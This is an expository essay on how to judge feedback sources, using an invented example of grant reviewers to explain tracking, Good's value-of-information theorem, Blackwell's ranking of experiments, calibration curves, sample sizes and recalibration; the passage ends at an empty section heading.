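# Is feedback useful only if it tracks the truth? Calibration, proper scoring and sources that seek approval

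## Feedback sources, signals and outcomes

A feedback source is a person, institution or system that gives an assessment of how good something is or how likely it is to succeed. Examples include teachers, peer reviewers, financial advisers, weather services, restaurant critics, credit-rating agencies and AI assistants. Most people have several sources that disagree, so they have to decide which ones to listen to.

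It is intuitively appealing to heed the sources whose judgements match what later happens, measure the match with the tools that statisticians developed for forecasts, and dismiss any source that depends on pleasing its audience. Whether this policy is good depends on several separate claims, and stating them precisely requires some vocabulary.

### Signals, outcomes and chances

Educators borrowed the word "feedback" from industry, where it meant information about a system's output that loops back into the system. *A Review of Feedback Models and Theories* (Lipnevich and Panadero, 2021) compares fourteen accounts of what the word has come to mean since. In a much-cited definition, Ramaprasad (1983) described feedback as information about the gap between where something is and where it ought to be, which counts as feedback only if someone uses it to change the gap. Kulhavy (1977) defined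 it more loosely, as any procedure that tells a learner whether an answer is right or wrong. The looser definition works better for the question of whom to heed, because people need to judge a source before they act on it.

Ramaprasad's account rightly requires that whoever compares the actual level with the desired one have data on both. The comparison is hard when the desired level is vague or unspoken. The comment "nearly there" on a draft, for example, leaves the desired level unspecified.

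A *signal* is what a source says on one occasion, such as a remark, a grade or a probability. An *outcome* is the later fact against which someone can compare the signal, such as whether a draft wins a grant or whether it rains. *A review of feedback models and typologies* (Panadero and Lipnevich, 2022) lists teachers, peers, the learner, computers, parents and the task itself as sources of feedback in education. The task differs from the others because it provides an outcome rather than a signal. An engineer whose bridge collapses learns a lot about her calculations without anyone giving an opinion on them.

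An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A research institute has 100 draft grant applications. In a trial year, the applicants submit all 100, and 40 win. Before the deadline, a reviewer called Ana reads every draft and states the probability that it will win. She gives 50 of the drafts a 70% chance, and 35 of them win. She gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them win.

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Someone who knows only that a draft came from this batch should put its chances at 40%.

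A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given another. Statisticians write the chance of A given B as P(A | B) and compute it by dividing the chance that both happen by the chance of B:

P(win | Ana says 70%) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

P(win | Ana says 10%) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10

Ana gives each of her two signals to half the drafts, so the win rates for the two signals must average to the base rate: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40. The chance that a draft wins given that Ana said 70% is different from the chance that Ana said 70% given that a draft won, which is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. An applicant with a new review needs the first figure, because she knows the signal but not yet the outcome.

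A source's signals *track* the outcome if the outcome's conditional probability depends on which signal the source gives. Ana's signals do, since a draft she rates at 70% wins far more often than one she rates at 10%. For signals to track the outcome, the stated numbers don't have to be right, and higher numbers don't even have to go with better drafts.

The last term is *expected value*, which is the sum of a quantity's possible values, each multiplied by its probability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a draft that Ana rates at 70% has an expected value of 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7 wins. A team with one draft from each of her two groups can expect 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 wins, which is the average over many such teams. The same calculation works for money, hours or points in a scoring system.

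The invented case treats the trial year's frequencies as the true chances, but in real records the two can differ by luck. If 50 drafts each had an independent 70% chance of winning, the number of winners would fall between 29 and 41 in roughly 19 years out of 20, so 35 winners in a single year give only a rough estimate of that chance.

### Results and reactions

A baker can learn that a recipe is bad from a result, such as a flat loaf, or from the reactions of customers, though they may be too polite to complain. The result is evidence about whether her belief about the recipe was correct, while the reactions primarily show whether other people like what she made or said. Most jobs provide both kinds of feedback. A fund manager finds out how her stocks performed and whether clients enjoyed her presentation, and one can be good while the other is bad for years.

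*Feedback from where?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), uses this contrast to criticise the movement's own organisations. Its author, Milan, had claimed in an earlier post that these communities had decided they could do without "tight feedback loops with reality". The follow-up concedes that they have plenty of feedback loops, but objects to where the feedback comes from. Milan says that Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge money to charity, concentrates on pledges signed when it should look at money given or, better still, at what the money achieved. Milan also says that the Against Malaria Foundation and the charity evaluator GiveWell count mosquito nets handed out when they should count malaria cases, and that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours makes the same mistake with advising calls and changed career plans. In Milan's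 view, such numbers reflect the opinions and decisions of other people in the community, and can keep rising whatever the real-world results.

Several of the organisations replied in the comments, and their replies make the essay look like a poor description of their work. 80,000 Hours said that it runs case studies of its most important career changes and interviews people who can assess the work that followed. It had recently handed those interviews to a third party so that politeness would distort the answers less. Founders Pledge, which collects pledges from entrepreneurs, said that the money figures were only its most prominent numbers and that it does evaluate the grants. Milan answered that he had written about what the organisations focus on, not everything they record. He also pressed Founders Pledge on the fair distinction between estimating in advance how effective a charity will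 be and checking afterwards what it did with the money. In a November 2022 note, he stood by his basic point but regretted some of the presentation.

Knowing that a measure counts people's decisions doesn't settle whether it carries information about results, as two of the replies illustrate. 80,000 Hours, which uses its number of calls as an early indicator, said it had checked that number against later career changes, weighted by their estimated impact, and found that it seemed to be a reasonable proxy. A record of calls and careers could confirm or refute this. Giving What We Can preferred counting active pledgers to counting donations because one billionaire can dominate a year's donation data. A measure further from the result may therefore be a steadier guide to it.

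Results can mislead too. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He thought the look of the tongue revealed the disease, and he felt his patients' tongues with his fingers before giving his diagnosis. He was always right because his hands were carrying the disease from one patient to the next, and every new case strengthened his false belief.

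Hogarth and his co-authors call a learning environment "kind" when feedback from outcomes is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. They ask whether the setting in which someone learns matches the setting in which she applies the lesson. For example, a personnel manager who hires only people with high scores on an entrance test never sees how the low scorers would have done, so her own policy removes evidence she needs to judge the test. If the people she hires also get the best mentors, they may do well because of the mentoring, and she may wrongly credit the test. If the local university lowers its admission standards, the pool of applicants may change without her noticing, and a lesson that was sound last year may no longer apply. Collecting more cases doesn't fix any of these problems, because the mismatch between the two settings is systematic, not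 random.

That is why the invented institute holds a trial year. If applicants submitted only the drafts that Ana liked, nobody would learn that 5 of the 50 she rated at 10% could win. The applicants also submit the drafts exactly as she read them, and the funder's panel never sees her ratings, so, unlike the physician, she can't cause the outcomes she predicts.

Whether something counts as an outcome or a reaction depends on the question that the person using the feedback wants answered. A grant decision, for example, is a panel's reaction to an application. For an applicant who needs the money, that decision is also the outcome, so a reviewer who can predict the panel's tastes is predicting what she cares about. A government that wants cures for diseases would treat the same decision as one more opinion to compare with what the research eventually finds. Users of feedback therefore have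 to choose the outcome before they can ask whether a source tracks it.

### The thesis in three claims

An *approval-optimised source* is one that its audience selects, pays or trains according to how much the audience likes what it says. With that term, the intuitive policy for choosing among sources comes down to three claims:

1. A feedback source is useful only if its signals track outcomes.
2. Calibration and proper scoring rules measure whether they do.
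3. Nobody can check an approval-optimised source against the world.

The first claim states a necessary condition, so it allows that a source might track outcomes and still be useless, perhaps because its advice arrives after the deadline. It rules out a source that helps people even though the chance of the outcome is the same whatever signal it gives. The claim also needs to specify for whom and for what feedback is "useful". Panadero and Lipnevich include motivation among the functions of feedback, alongside learning and performance, so a defender of the claim has to say whether encouragement counts.

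The second claim is about two measures, calibration and proper scoring rules. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A proper scoring rule scores probabilities against outcomes so that an honest report has the best expected score. Both are well defined, but we need to test whether they measure tracking itself or only something that tends to accompany it.

The third claim is about incentives, and its "nobody can" is strong. It could mean that comparison with outcomes is impossible even in principle, that it is possible but teaches nothing, or only that people who enjoy the source's praise never make the comparison. *Feedback from where?* quotes a commenter who describes something like the last possibility, in organisations that forget discouraging information and reward positive stories over true ones, largely because their members expect shame if the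 numbers are bad.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy 1993) separated a similar mix of ideas in weather forecasting by distinguishing three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgement given what she knows, in the wording of a verification guide from the Australian weather-research body CAWCR. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and observations. *Value* is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people get from using forecasts to make decisions. In these terms, the first claim is that feedback has value only if it has one aspect of quality, and the second is about how to measure quality. The third starts from a worry about consistency, that a source which wants to be liked won't say what it thinks, and draws a conclusion about whether anyone can find out the source's quality.

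The claims are independent enough to need separate tests. A theorem about scoring rules can't show that encouragement is worthless, and a flatterer whose record is easy to inspect wouldn't show that feedback needn't track the truth.

### Five reviewers

Ana has four colleagues, who read the same 100 drafts in the same trial year.

Ben says 40% for every draft. Cleo wants to be liked and says 90% for every draft. Dev divides the drafts into the same two groups as Ana but swaps her numbers, saying 10% where she says 70% and 70% where she says 10%. Eli also finds Ana's two groups, but he says 95% where she says 70% and 60% where she says 10%.

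| Reviewer | Stated chance of winning | Drafts | Wins | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Ana | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Ben | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Cleo | 90% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Dev | 10% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Dev | 70% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Eli | 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Eli | 60% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The drafts and the panel's decisions are the same in every row, so the reviewers can differ only in what they said. The table doesn't include their motives. We know Cleo's only because the story states it. Eli might be a flatterer or an optimist, or he might not know how many applications fail. Dev might be malicious or might have misread the form.

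An applicant who opens next year's review will see one number and no table. For the same draft, Ana might say 10%, Ben 40% (as he tells everybody), Cleo 90%, Dev 70% and Eli 60%. Suppose next year's drafts and panel are much like this year's, and the reviewers' habits don't change. Which of the five reviewers should the applicant keep?

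## When a signal helps a decision

Which reviewer the applicant should keep depends on how she uses the number. Suppose submitting a draft costs $30,000 and winning pays $100,000. If a draft's chance of winning is p, submitting it has an expected payoff of 100p − 30 thousand dollars, while not submitting it has a payoff of zero. Submitting is therefore worthwhile if p is above 30%.

Without a reviewer, the applicant can only estimate a 40% chance of success for every draft. Submitting a draft is worth 40 − 30 = 10 on average, so she submits them all. With Ana's reviews, she submits the drafts rated at 70%, which are worth 40 each on average, and shelves those rated at 10%, which would lose 20 each on average. Half the drafts fall into each group, so she averages 20 per draft instead of 10.

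Ben rates every draft at 40% and Cleo rates every draft at 90%. Both ratings are above 30%, so the applicant submits everything and gets 10 per draft, the same as with no reviewer. Trusting Dev's ratings is worse than having no reviewer. She submits the 50 drafts he rates at 70% and loses an average of 20 on each, which is −10 per draft over the whole batch. If she has seen the trial year's record, she can instead submit the drafts he rates at 10% and get 20. Eli rates every draft above 30%, so she gets 10 if she trusts his ratings. Once she knows that only 10% of his "60%" drafts win, she shelves those and also gets 20.

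| Reviewer | Right calls out of 100 | Average payoff at face value | Average payoff with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Ben | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleo | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Dev | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Eli | 40 | 10 | 20 |

In the "right calls" column, a number above 50% counts as a prediction that the draft will win, and a number below 50% as a prediction that it will lose. Ben makes three times as many right calls as Dev, but an applicant who has the record should pay for Dev's reviews rather than Ben's. An applicant who has to take reviewers at their word should accept only Ana's reviews.

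### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good published a general version of this argument in 1967. It concerns a *Bayesian*, someone who assigns probabilities to events, updates them by conditioning on what she learns, and picks the act with the highest expected payoff. Good proved that free information can't lower a Bayesian's expected payoff, and that it raises it if there is any chance the information will change her choice.

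The short proof in Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* compares two quantities calculated from P(s), the chance of receiving signal s, and E(a | s), the expected payoff of act a among the cases with that signal.

Choosing before the signal: the maximum over acts a of Σ P(s) × E(a | s)

Choosing after the signal: Σ P(s) × (the maximum over acts a of E(a | s))

Someone who chooses first must apply one act to every case, while someone who waits can pick the best act for each signal. Waiting can't be worse, because she is still free to pick the same act every time. For Ana's reviews, where the acts are submitting and shelving, the figures are:

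Before: max(0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−20), 0) = 10

After: 0.5 × max(40, 0) + 0.5 × max(−20, 0) = 20

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that wants the highest total income does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each US state as by imposing one regime on the whole country, since it could always choose the same regime for every state.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched a version of this in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

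Feedback is often vaguer than a number on a form. An applicant might leave a conversation with a reviewer much more confident in her draft without being able to say which remark made the difference. Skyrms describes a proof by Paul Graves that covers such cases. The proof requires her to trust her later judgement in advance. Supposing that she will end up at 70%, she must already put the draft's chance at 70%. This condition fails if she expects the reviewer's charm to inflate her confidence.

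### Signals that leave the choice alone

Suppose 40% of drafts win after every signal the reviewer might give. Then a draft is worth 10 whatever the signal, so submitting is always the best choice and the review is worth nothing. Ramsey reached the same conclusion about evidence that is irrelevant to the fact a decision depends on, in a 1920s manuscript published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

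Believing an irrelevant signal can do harm. If a reviewer tossed a coin to decide whether to say 70% or 10%, an applicant who believed him would shelve half her drafts at random. She would forgo an average of 10 on each shelved draft, so her average across all drafts would fall from 10 to 5.

The first claim of the thesis is therefore right about feedback used as information, but it must allow for what the applicant already knows. A reviewer might sort the drafts as Ana does but toss a coin before each review and swap the two numbers if it lands heads. Half of the drafts he rates at 70% would then come from the good group and half from the bad group, so 40% of them would win, and the same would be true of those he rates at 10%. His reviews are useless by themselves, and so is a list of his coin tosses, but an applicant who has both can undo the swaps and average 20.

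Eli's reviews track the outcome, but they add nothing for an applicant who already has Ana's, because he sorts the drafts into the same two groups as she does. A source is useful for a decision only if its signals change the chances *given everything else the applicant knows*.

Tracking the truth doesn't guarantee value, either. If submitting cost only 5, even the drafts that Ana rates at 10% would be worth submitting, so her reviews wouldn't change the decision. If it cost 80, the applicant would shelve every draft with or without her. Her reviews are worth something only when the cost is between 10 and 70. They are worth most, 15 per draft, when the cost is 40, because an applicant without a reviewer would then be indifferent between submitting and shelving.

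Ramsey's version has no such thresholds because he assumed that people can adjust their actions by small amounts, so any change in the probability shifts the best act a little. An applicant deciding how many hours to spend polishing a draft is closer to his case than one deciding only whether to submit it. The first applicant can benefit from a review that moves the chance only from 40% to 45%.

### Sources that are reliably wrong

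Dev is fictional, but the marketing paper *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) identified real customers like him, who systematically buy new products that flop. The more of a new product these customers buy, the less likely it is to succeed.

According to MIT News, the researchers examined 77,744 customers who bought 8,809 new products between 2003 and 2005. They counted a product as a failure if stores dropped it within three years, and about 40% of the products lasted that long. The "harbingers" were customers whose purchases failed at least half the time. A product's probability of success fell by 31% when harbingers' share of its sales rose from 25% to 50%, and by 56% when harbingers bought it at least three times.

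A 50% failure rate may be notable even though 60% of all the products failed. Products that survive presumably sell more, so a typical purchase would fail less often than a typical product. The purchases are also unlikely to have caused the failures, since sales normally help a product stay on the shelf. A retailer could treat these shoppers' enthusiasm as a warning, as the applicant does with Dev's.

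Reversing a source's judgments requires a record of outcomes. The applicant can reverse Dev's ratings because 35 of the 50 drafts he rated at 10% won. Without such a record, reversal is an easy excuse for ignoring criticism. *Optimizing For Approval And Disapproval*, a forum post about contributing to intellectual communities, recommends welcoming rude disapproval. It argues that if a community has a blind spot, its disapproval will correlate negatively with the truth, and a writer can learn to invert it. That may be true of some communities, but the post defines "valid" disapproval as disapproval that the recipient considers valid, and advises writers to go by their own evaluation. A writer who follows this advice will conclude that her critics are reliably wrong whether or not they are. Inverting criticism also doesn't help if the critics' mistakes have no consistent direction.

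### Three meanings of "track"

So far, "tracking" has had its statistical meaning, that different signals go with different chances of the outcome. In everyday speech, a source that tracks the truth gets each case right. A reviewer who did that would pick out exactly the 40 winning drafts, and the applicant would gain 70 on each, an average of 28 per draft over the whole batch. Ana's reviews yield an average of 20 because 15 of the drafts she rates at 70% lose and 5 of those she rates at 10% would have won. The applicant is much better off with Ana than without her, so a source can be useful without being right in every case.

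Philosophers have a third sense, which concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, was trying to say what turns a true belief into knowledge. He proposed that a person's true belief *tracks the truth* if she meets two conditions:

- If it weren't true, she wouldn't believe it.
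- If it were true, she would believe it.

Nozick discusses the case of Henry, who drives through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is one. Unknown to him, the area is full of papier-mâché copies. His belief is true, but he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because he would have believed the same thing if he had been looking at a copy. If the only copies were in another country, they wouldn't matter, because Nozick considers only situations close to the actual one. Becker and Black describe the underlying idea as the ability to distinguish the situation in which a belief is true from those in which it is false.

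We can apply the same test to reviewers by asking whether they would have said something else if the draft had been a loser. Suppose a sixth reviewer, Gus, looks only at the layout. In the trial year, the 50 drafts in the good group all came from experienced teams that used a professional template, and none of the other 50 used it. Gus says 70% when he sees the template and 10% when he doesn't. His record is identical to Ana's, and an applicant who followed him would have averaged 20.

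If the team behind one of the winning drafts had used the same template for a bad idea, Ana, who reads the proposals, would have given it a low rating, while Gus would still have said 70%. The following year, the institute gives the template to everyone. Gus rates all 100 drafts at 70%, and 40 win. The applicant's average falls to 10 with Gus but stays at 20 with Ana. She couldn't have told the two reviewers apart using only the trial year's figures. She would have had to ask Gus how he reads drafts, or give him a weak draft in a good template.

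The counterfactual test is imprecise because a draft could have been weaker in different ways. If novices had written it, it wouldn't have used the template, and Gus would have rated it at 10%. Whether he passes therefore depends on which way of being weaker is closest to the actual case, and Nozick relies on an intuitive understanding of such conditionals. Roush's book *Tracking Truth* replaces the counterfactuals in Nozick's account with conditional probabilities, as Arló-Costa explains in a review. That brings the philosophical sense much closer to the statistical one, but we would still have to decide whether the probabilities describe the trial year's drafts or next year's.

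The statistical sense is enough for Good's theorem, as long as the dependence holds among the drafts the applicant is about to decide on. Nozick's condition matters to her because it gives her reason to expect a past correlation to continue, though it can't guarantee this. Even Ana's reviews could stop tracking the outcome if the funder appointed a panel with different tastes.

### Ranking sources for every decision

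Sometimes people have to choose a source before they know which decisions they will face. For example, an institute that hires a reviewer for five years can't predict what submissions will cost in the fifth. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one source, or "experiment", more informative than another if someone who uses it can do at least as well in every decision problem as someone who uses the other.

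Blackwell connected this to adding random noise to a signal. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls the result a *garbling* of the original signal. Suppose an assistant copies out Ana's ratings and, at random, writes down the wrong one of her two numbers one time in ten. Drafts marked 70% in the copy would then win 64% of the time, and those marked 10% would win 16% of the time. At a cost of 30, the applicant would average 17 with the copy and 20 with the original. No change in the costs or prizes could make the copy better than the original, because anyone who has the original can add the same noise herself.

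Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, then the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states of the world, such as winning and losing. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and then removes that restriction.

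The ordering ignores what the signals are called, so Ana, Dev and Eli rank equally. Ben and Cleo tie for last because each always gives the same number, which anyone could do without reading a draft.

Many pairs of sources can't be ranked. Suppose another reviewer, Hana, can spot 20 drafts that are certain to win but can't distinguish among the other 80, of which 20 win. When submitting costs 30, the applicant gains an average of 14 per draft with Hana's reviews and 20 with Ana's. When it costs 80, the applicant gains nothing from Ana's reviews but still averages 4 per draft with Hana's, by submitting only the 20 certain winners and gaining 20 on each. Neither reviewer is better for every decision, so neither's signals are a garbled version of the other's.

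Blackwell's 1951 paper contains an easy test for comparing sources that give only two signals about a win-or-lose outcome. One source is more informative than another if its low signal goes with a lower chance of winning and its high signal with a higher chance. Ana's signals go with chances of 10% and 70%, and the assistant's with 16% and 64%, so Ana is more informative. Hana's chances of 25% and 100% are both higher than Ana's, so neither of the two is more informative than the other.

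Blackwell also applied the ordering to a sampling problem. A statistician knows how common two traits are and wants to find out whether they occur together at the rate expected by chance or at some other specified rate. If 10% of the population were left-handed and 30% were short-sighted, she would learn most by sampling left-handed people and least by sampling people who are not left-handed. The ordering would not rank sampling short-sighted people against sampling people with normal sight.

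In *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, Chen (2025) proposes weaker rankings to rank more pairs of sources, and applies them to decisions between two actions, such as submitting and shelving. These rankings can't settle the choice between Ana and Hana, because the two examples that favor different sources are both decisions between two actions. When the outcome is win or lose, comparing sources across all two-action decisions gives the same result as Blackwell's ordering. Weaker rankings can help only when the outcome has more than two possible values, for instance if the funder can also pay for half a project.

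### Where Good's theorem stops

Good's theorem is about free information, and reviews are rarely free. Ana's reviews are worth 10 per draft to the applicant, who should do without them if the fee and the delay together cost her more than that. Wheeler describes a traditional Bayesian view on which the supposed exceptions to Good's principle all involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, counting this cost leaves an ordinary trade-off between better choices and the cost of learning.

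The theorem also concerns what a person *expects* by her own probabilities, which can be badly wrong. An applicant who takes Dev's numbers at face value expects to average 20 and gets −10. Ahmed and Salow cite Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to faults in how people process information, including taking signals at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the decision-maker is certain she will update correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who knows that she panics at bad reviews may be right not to read them. She might still benefit from them by asking a colleague to submit whatever Ana rates at 70%. This fits the principle that Ahmed and Salow propose in place of Good's, which is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely, even if one never learns it.

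Ahmed and Salow also describe a careful reasoner who does worse by looking. She can glance at an unmarked clock with one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, but she can't tell neighbouring positions apart. One bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the position is odd, and another has the same terms for even positions. If she doesn't look, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so she declines both. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she can narrow it down only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even numbers and loses. Wherever the hand points, the same reasoning leads her to buy the losing bet.

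One objection is that she would give the most weight to the true, middle position and so choose the right bet. Ahmed and Salow reply that suitably priced bets still produce the problem as long as she gives that position less than half of her confidence. The case requires someone who can't tell exactly what evidence she has received. A reviewer's tone of voice could leave someone unsure in this way, but it is hard to see how a number on a form could.

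Some people also dislike risk in a way that conflicts with maximising expected payoffs. Many prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but they also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In Ahmed and Salow's version of this puzzle, the Allais paradox, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and free information would reveal whether it is above 11. If the number is 11 or lower, the two choices become identical, so a consistent person would have to reverse one of her original preferences. She may therefore prefer not to know. Theorists disagree about whether such preferences are rational, but if they are, refusing free information can be rational too.

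Finally, finding something out can change the situation. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, he is sure it is dry because he has already lit it to check.

Other people's reactions can have the same effect. Suppose the cost of 30 is a fee that an agency charges for handling each draft, and the agency needs 3,000 a year to stay open. When the applicants start to use Ana, they submit only 50 drafts, so the agency doubles its fee to 60. Each of those drafts is now worth 70 − 60 = 10, and the average over all 100 falls to 5, half of what it was before the reviews. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because the use of reviews changed the fee. A single applicant can't avoid the loss by giving up Ana, because at a fee of 60 an unreviewed draft isn't worth submitting.

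The source can also react. If Dev finds out that applicants are reversing his numbers, he may stop swapping them, and anyone who keeps reversing them will drop from 20 to −10.

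## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match what happens

The applicant could act on Ana's numbers without seeing her record because they matched the results. Of the drafts she rated at 70%, 70% won, and of those she rated at 10%, 10% won. A source is *calibrated* if this holds for every probability it states. If x stands for any of those probabilities, the condition is:

P(win | source says x) = x

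A source can be calibrated without using many different probabilities or extreme ones. Calibration applies only to sources that give probabilities. The comment "nearly there" can track the outcome, but it is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because it gives no probability to compare with the record.

### Drawing the curve

A *calibration curve* compares a source's stated probabilities with what happened. To draw one, we group the source's past forecasts by stated probability and calculate how often the outcome occurred in each group. Each group gives one point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated source lie on the diagonal.

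When a forecaster uses many different probabilities, only a few forecasts share each one, so researchers usually group neighbouring probabilities together. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this. An experimenter asks someone for a series of probability forecasts, such as her chance of winning the current hand of bridge, sorts them into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and plots the frequency of wins in each bin against the bin's midpoint.

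Binning can distort a calibration plot. If each bin is plotted at its midpoint, a player who always says 71% and wins 71% of the time can appear at 75% on the horizontal axis and look slightly overconfident. Plotting the average stated probability in each bin fixes this, but it doesn't help if the bins are too wide. If we put all of Dev's forecasts into one bin, his average forecast is 40% and 40% of the drafts won, so he lands exactly on the diagonal even though he has everything backwards.

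Foster and Hart (2023) summarise a curve in one number with a calibration score. The score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of the outcome among forecasts with that same probability. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Dev's score is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.36.

| Reviewer | Points on the curve (stated, observed) | Calibration score | Do the signals track the outcome? |
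|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (10%, 10%) and (70%, 70%) | 0 | Yes |
| Ben | (40%, 40%) | 0 | No |
| Cleo | (90%, 40%) | 0.25 | No |
| Dev | (10%, 70%) and (70%, 10%) | 0.36 | Yes |
| Eli | (60%, 10%) and (95%, 70%) | 0.16 | Yes |

Ana and Ben both have perfect scores, although only Ana can tell one draft from another. Dev has the worst score of the five, but an applicant who has the trial year's record averages 20 with Dev's reviews and 10 with Ben's or Cleo's.

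Foster and Hart give a more extreme example of the contrast between Ana and Ben. In a place where it rains every other day, one forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first one's forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The second claim of the thesis, that calibration measures whether signals track outcomes, is therefore wrong as it stands. But if a calibrated source uses at least two different numbers, the chance of the outcome differs between them, which is what tracking means. The only calibrated sources that fail to track are those that, like Ben, always state the base rate. Ana differs from Ben in *resolution*, the extent to which the win rates for a source's different signals depart from the base rate. The Brier score, a standard way of scoring probabilities,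 takes account of both calibration and resolution.

Calibration also makes a source safe to take at face value. When Ana says 70%, the applicant chooses the best act for a draft with a 70% chance of winning. Because 70% of those drafts do win, that act is the best one for the group. The same holds for any calibrated source, so trusting one can't leave the applicant worse off on average than having no reviewer. Ben's reviews are useless but do no harm, while taking Dev's at face value cuts her average from 10 to −10.

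### How many cases a test needs

The five reviewers' curves are tidy because the example leaves out luck. In a real record, if each of n drafts has an independent chance p of winning, the share that wins will typically miss p by about one *standard error*:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A gap between what a source says and what happens starts to look like more than luck when it is about twice the standard error. Setting the gap d equal to twice that formula and solving for n gives:

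n ≈ 4p(1 − p) / d²

The number of cases needed therefore grows with 1/d², so a gap half as large takes four times as many cases to detect. At a stated probability of 70%, the formula gives 21 cases for a gap of 20 percentage points, 84 for a gap of 10 and 336 for a gap of 5. These figures are optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly d, the observed gap will be smaller than d about half the time by chance, and the test will miss it.

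Suppose a reviewer gives drafts a 70% chance of winning when their true chance is 60%. With 50 drafts, an examiner would accept anything from 29 to 41 wins as consistent with 70%. The drafts would win 30 times on average, so the examiner has only about a one in three chance of noticing the error. With 200 drafts, the acceptable range is 127 to 153 wins, the average is 120, and the chance of noticing rises to about five in six. If the true chance were 65%, the examiner would need about 800 drafts for similar odds, which would take 16 years at an institute that sees 50 a year.

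Each point on the curve needs enough forecasts of its own. Spreading 100 forecasts evenly over ten bins leaves only ten in each. In the middle of the scale, a bin of ten can miss the diagonal by 30 percentage points through luck alone. A curve from a small sample is therefore weak evidence about a source's calibration, whether it looks ragged or smooth.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1985) argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that calibration surveys are useless unless analysts consider how the questions are connected. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 50 drafts a 70% chance of winning funding, and then the government abolishes the funder. Her record shows 50 misses, but she made only one mistake, failing to foresee the government's decision. Milder connections, such as a panel in a generous mood, have the same effect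 on a smaller scale, so the record provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

### Recalibration

An applicant who has a source's record can correct its numbers. *Recalibration* replaces each number a source gives with how often the outcome happened in past cases where the source gave that number. In the trial year, 70% of the drafts that Eli rated at 95% won, so next year she reads his "95%" as 70%. She reads his "60%" as 10%. For Dev, "10%" becomes 70% and "70%" becomes 10%. After recalibration, both men's reviews are identical to Ana's.

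Cleo says "90%" for every draft, so recalibration changes all her forecasts to 40%, making them the same as Ben's. This still helps an applicant who would otherwise believe her. If submitting a draft cost 50, an applicant who believed Cleo would submit every draft and lose 10 per draft on average, while one who read 90% as 40% would submit none and lose nothing. But recalibration can't help the applicant identify the good drafts, because Cleo gives them all the same forecast.

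Recalibration doesn't require numbers from the source. *Feedback calibration*, a short forum post that grew out of a chat among amateur musicians, applies the idea to praise. When a friend calls someone's song "nice", the post suggests working out what that means from what the friend says about other people's recordings. If Bob shares violin playing that is obviously off key, and Carol tells him that it's nice but the intonation could be a bit better, listeners learn how bad playing can be and still get a "nice" from Carol. They also learn how bluntly people in the group speak, which helps them comment on other people's songs.

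With enough examples, the musician could turn this into a table like the one for Eli. Suppose Carol has called 20 recordings "nice" and 10 "lovely", and the musician thinks 4 of the "nice" ones and 8 of the "lovely" ones are good. "Nice" from Carol then means about a 20% chance that a recording is good, and "lovely" means about 80%. If she calls everything "nice", the musician learns that he can't use the word to tell which recordings are good.

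The method has two weaknesses that the grant example doesn't. First, the musician compares Carol's words with his own opinion of Bob's playing, not with an outcome, so he learns what he would think of his own song if he could hear it as he hears other people's. That is useful because it is hard to judge one's own work, but if he has a poor ear, the table will reflect his errors. Second, the method works only if Carol talks to him as she talks to Bob. If she is gentler with close friends, her remarks to Bob are the wrong record to use. *Feedback calibration* also suggests asking listeners about their behaviour, such as how often they played the song and whether they listened to the end, which helps with the first problem.

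### The calibrated counterpart

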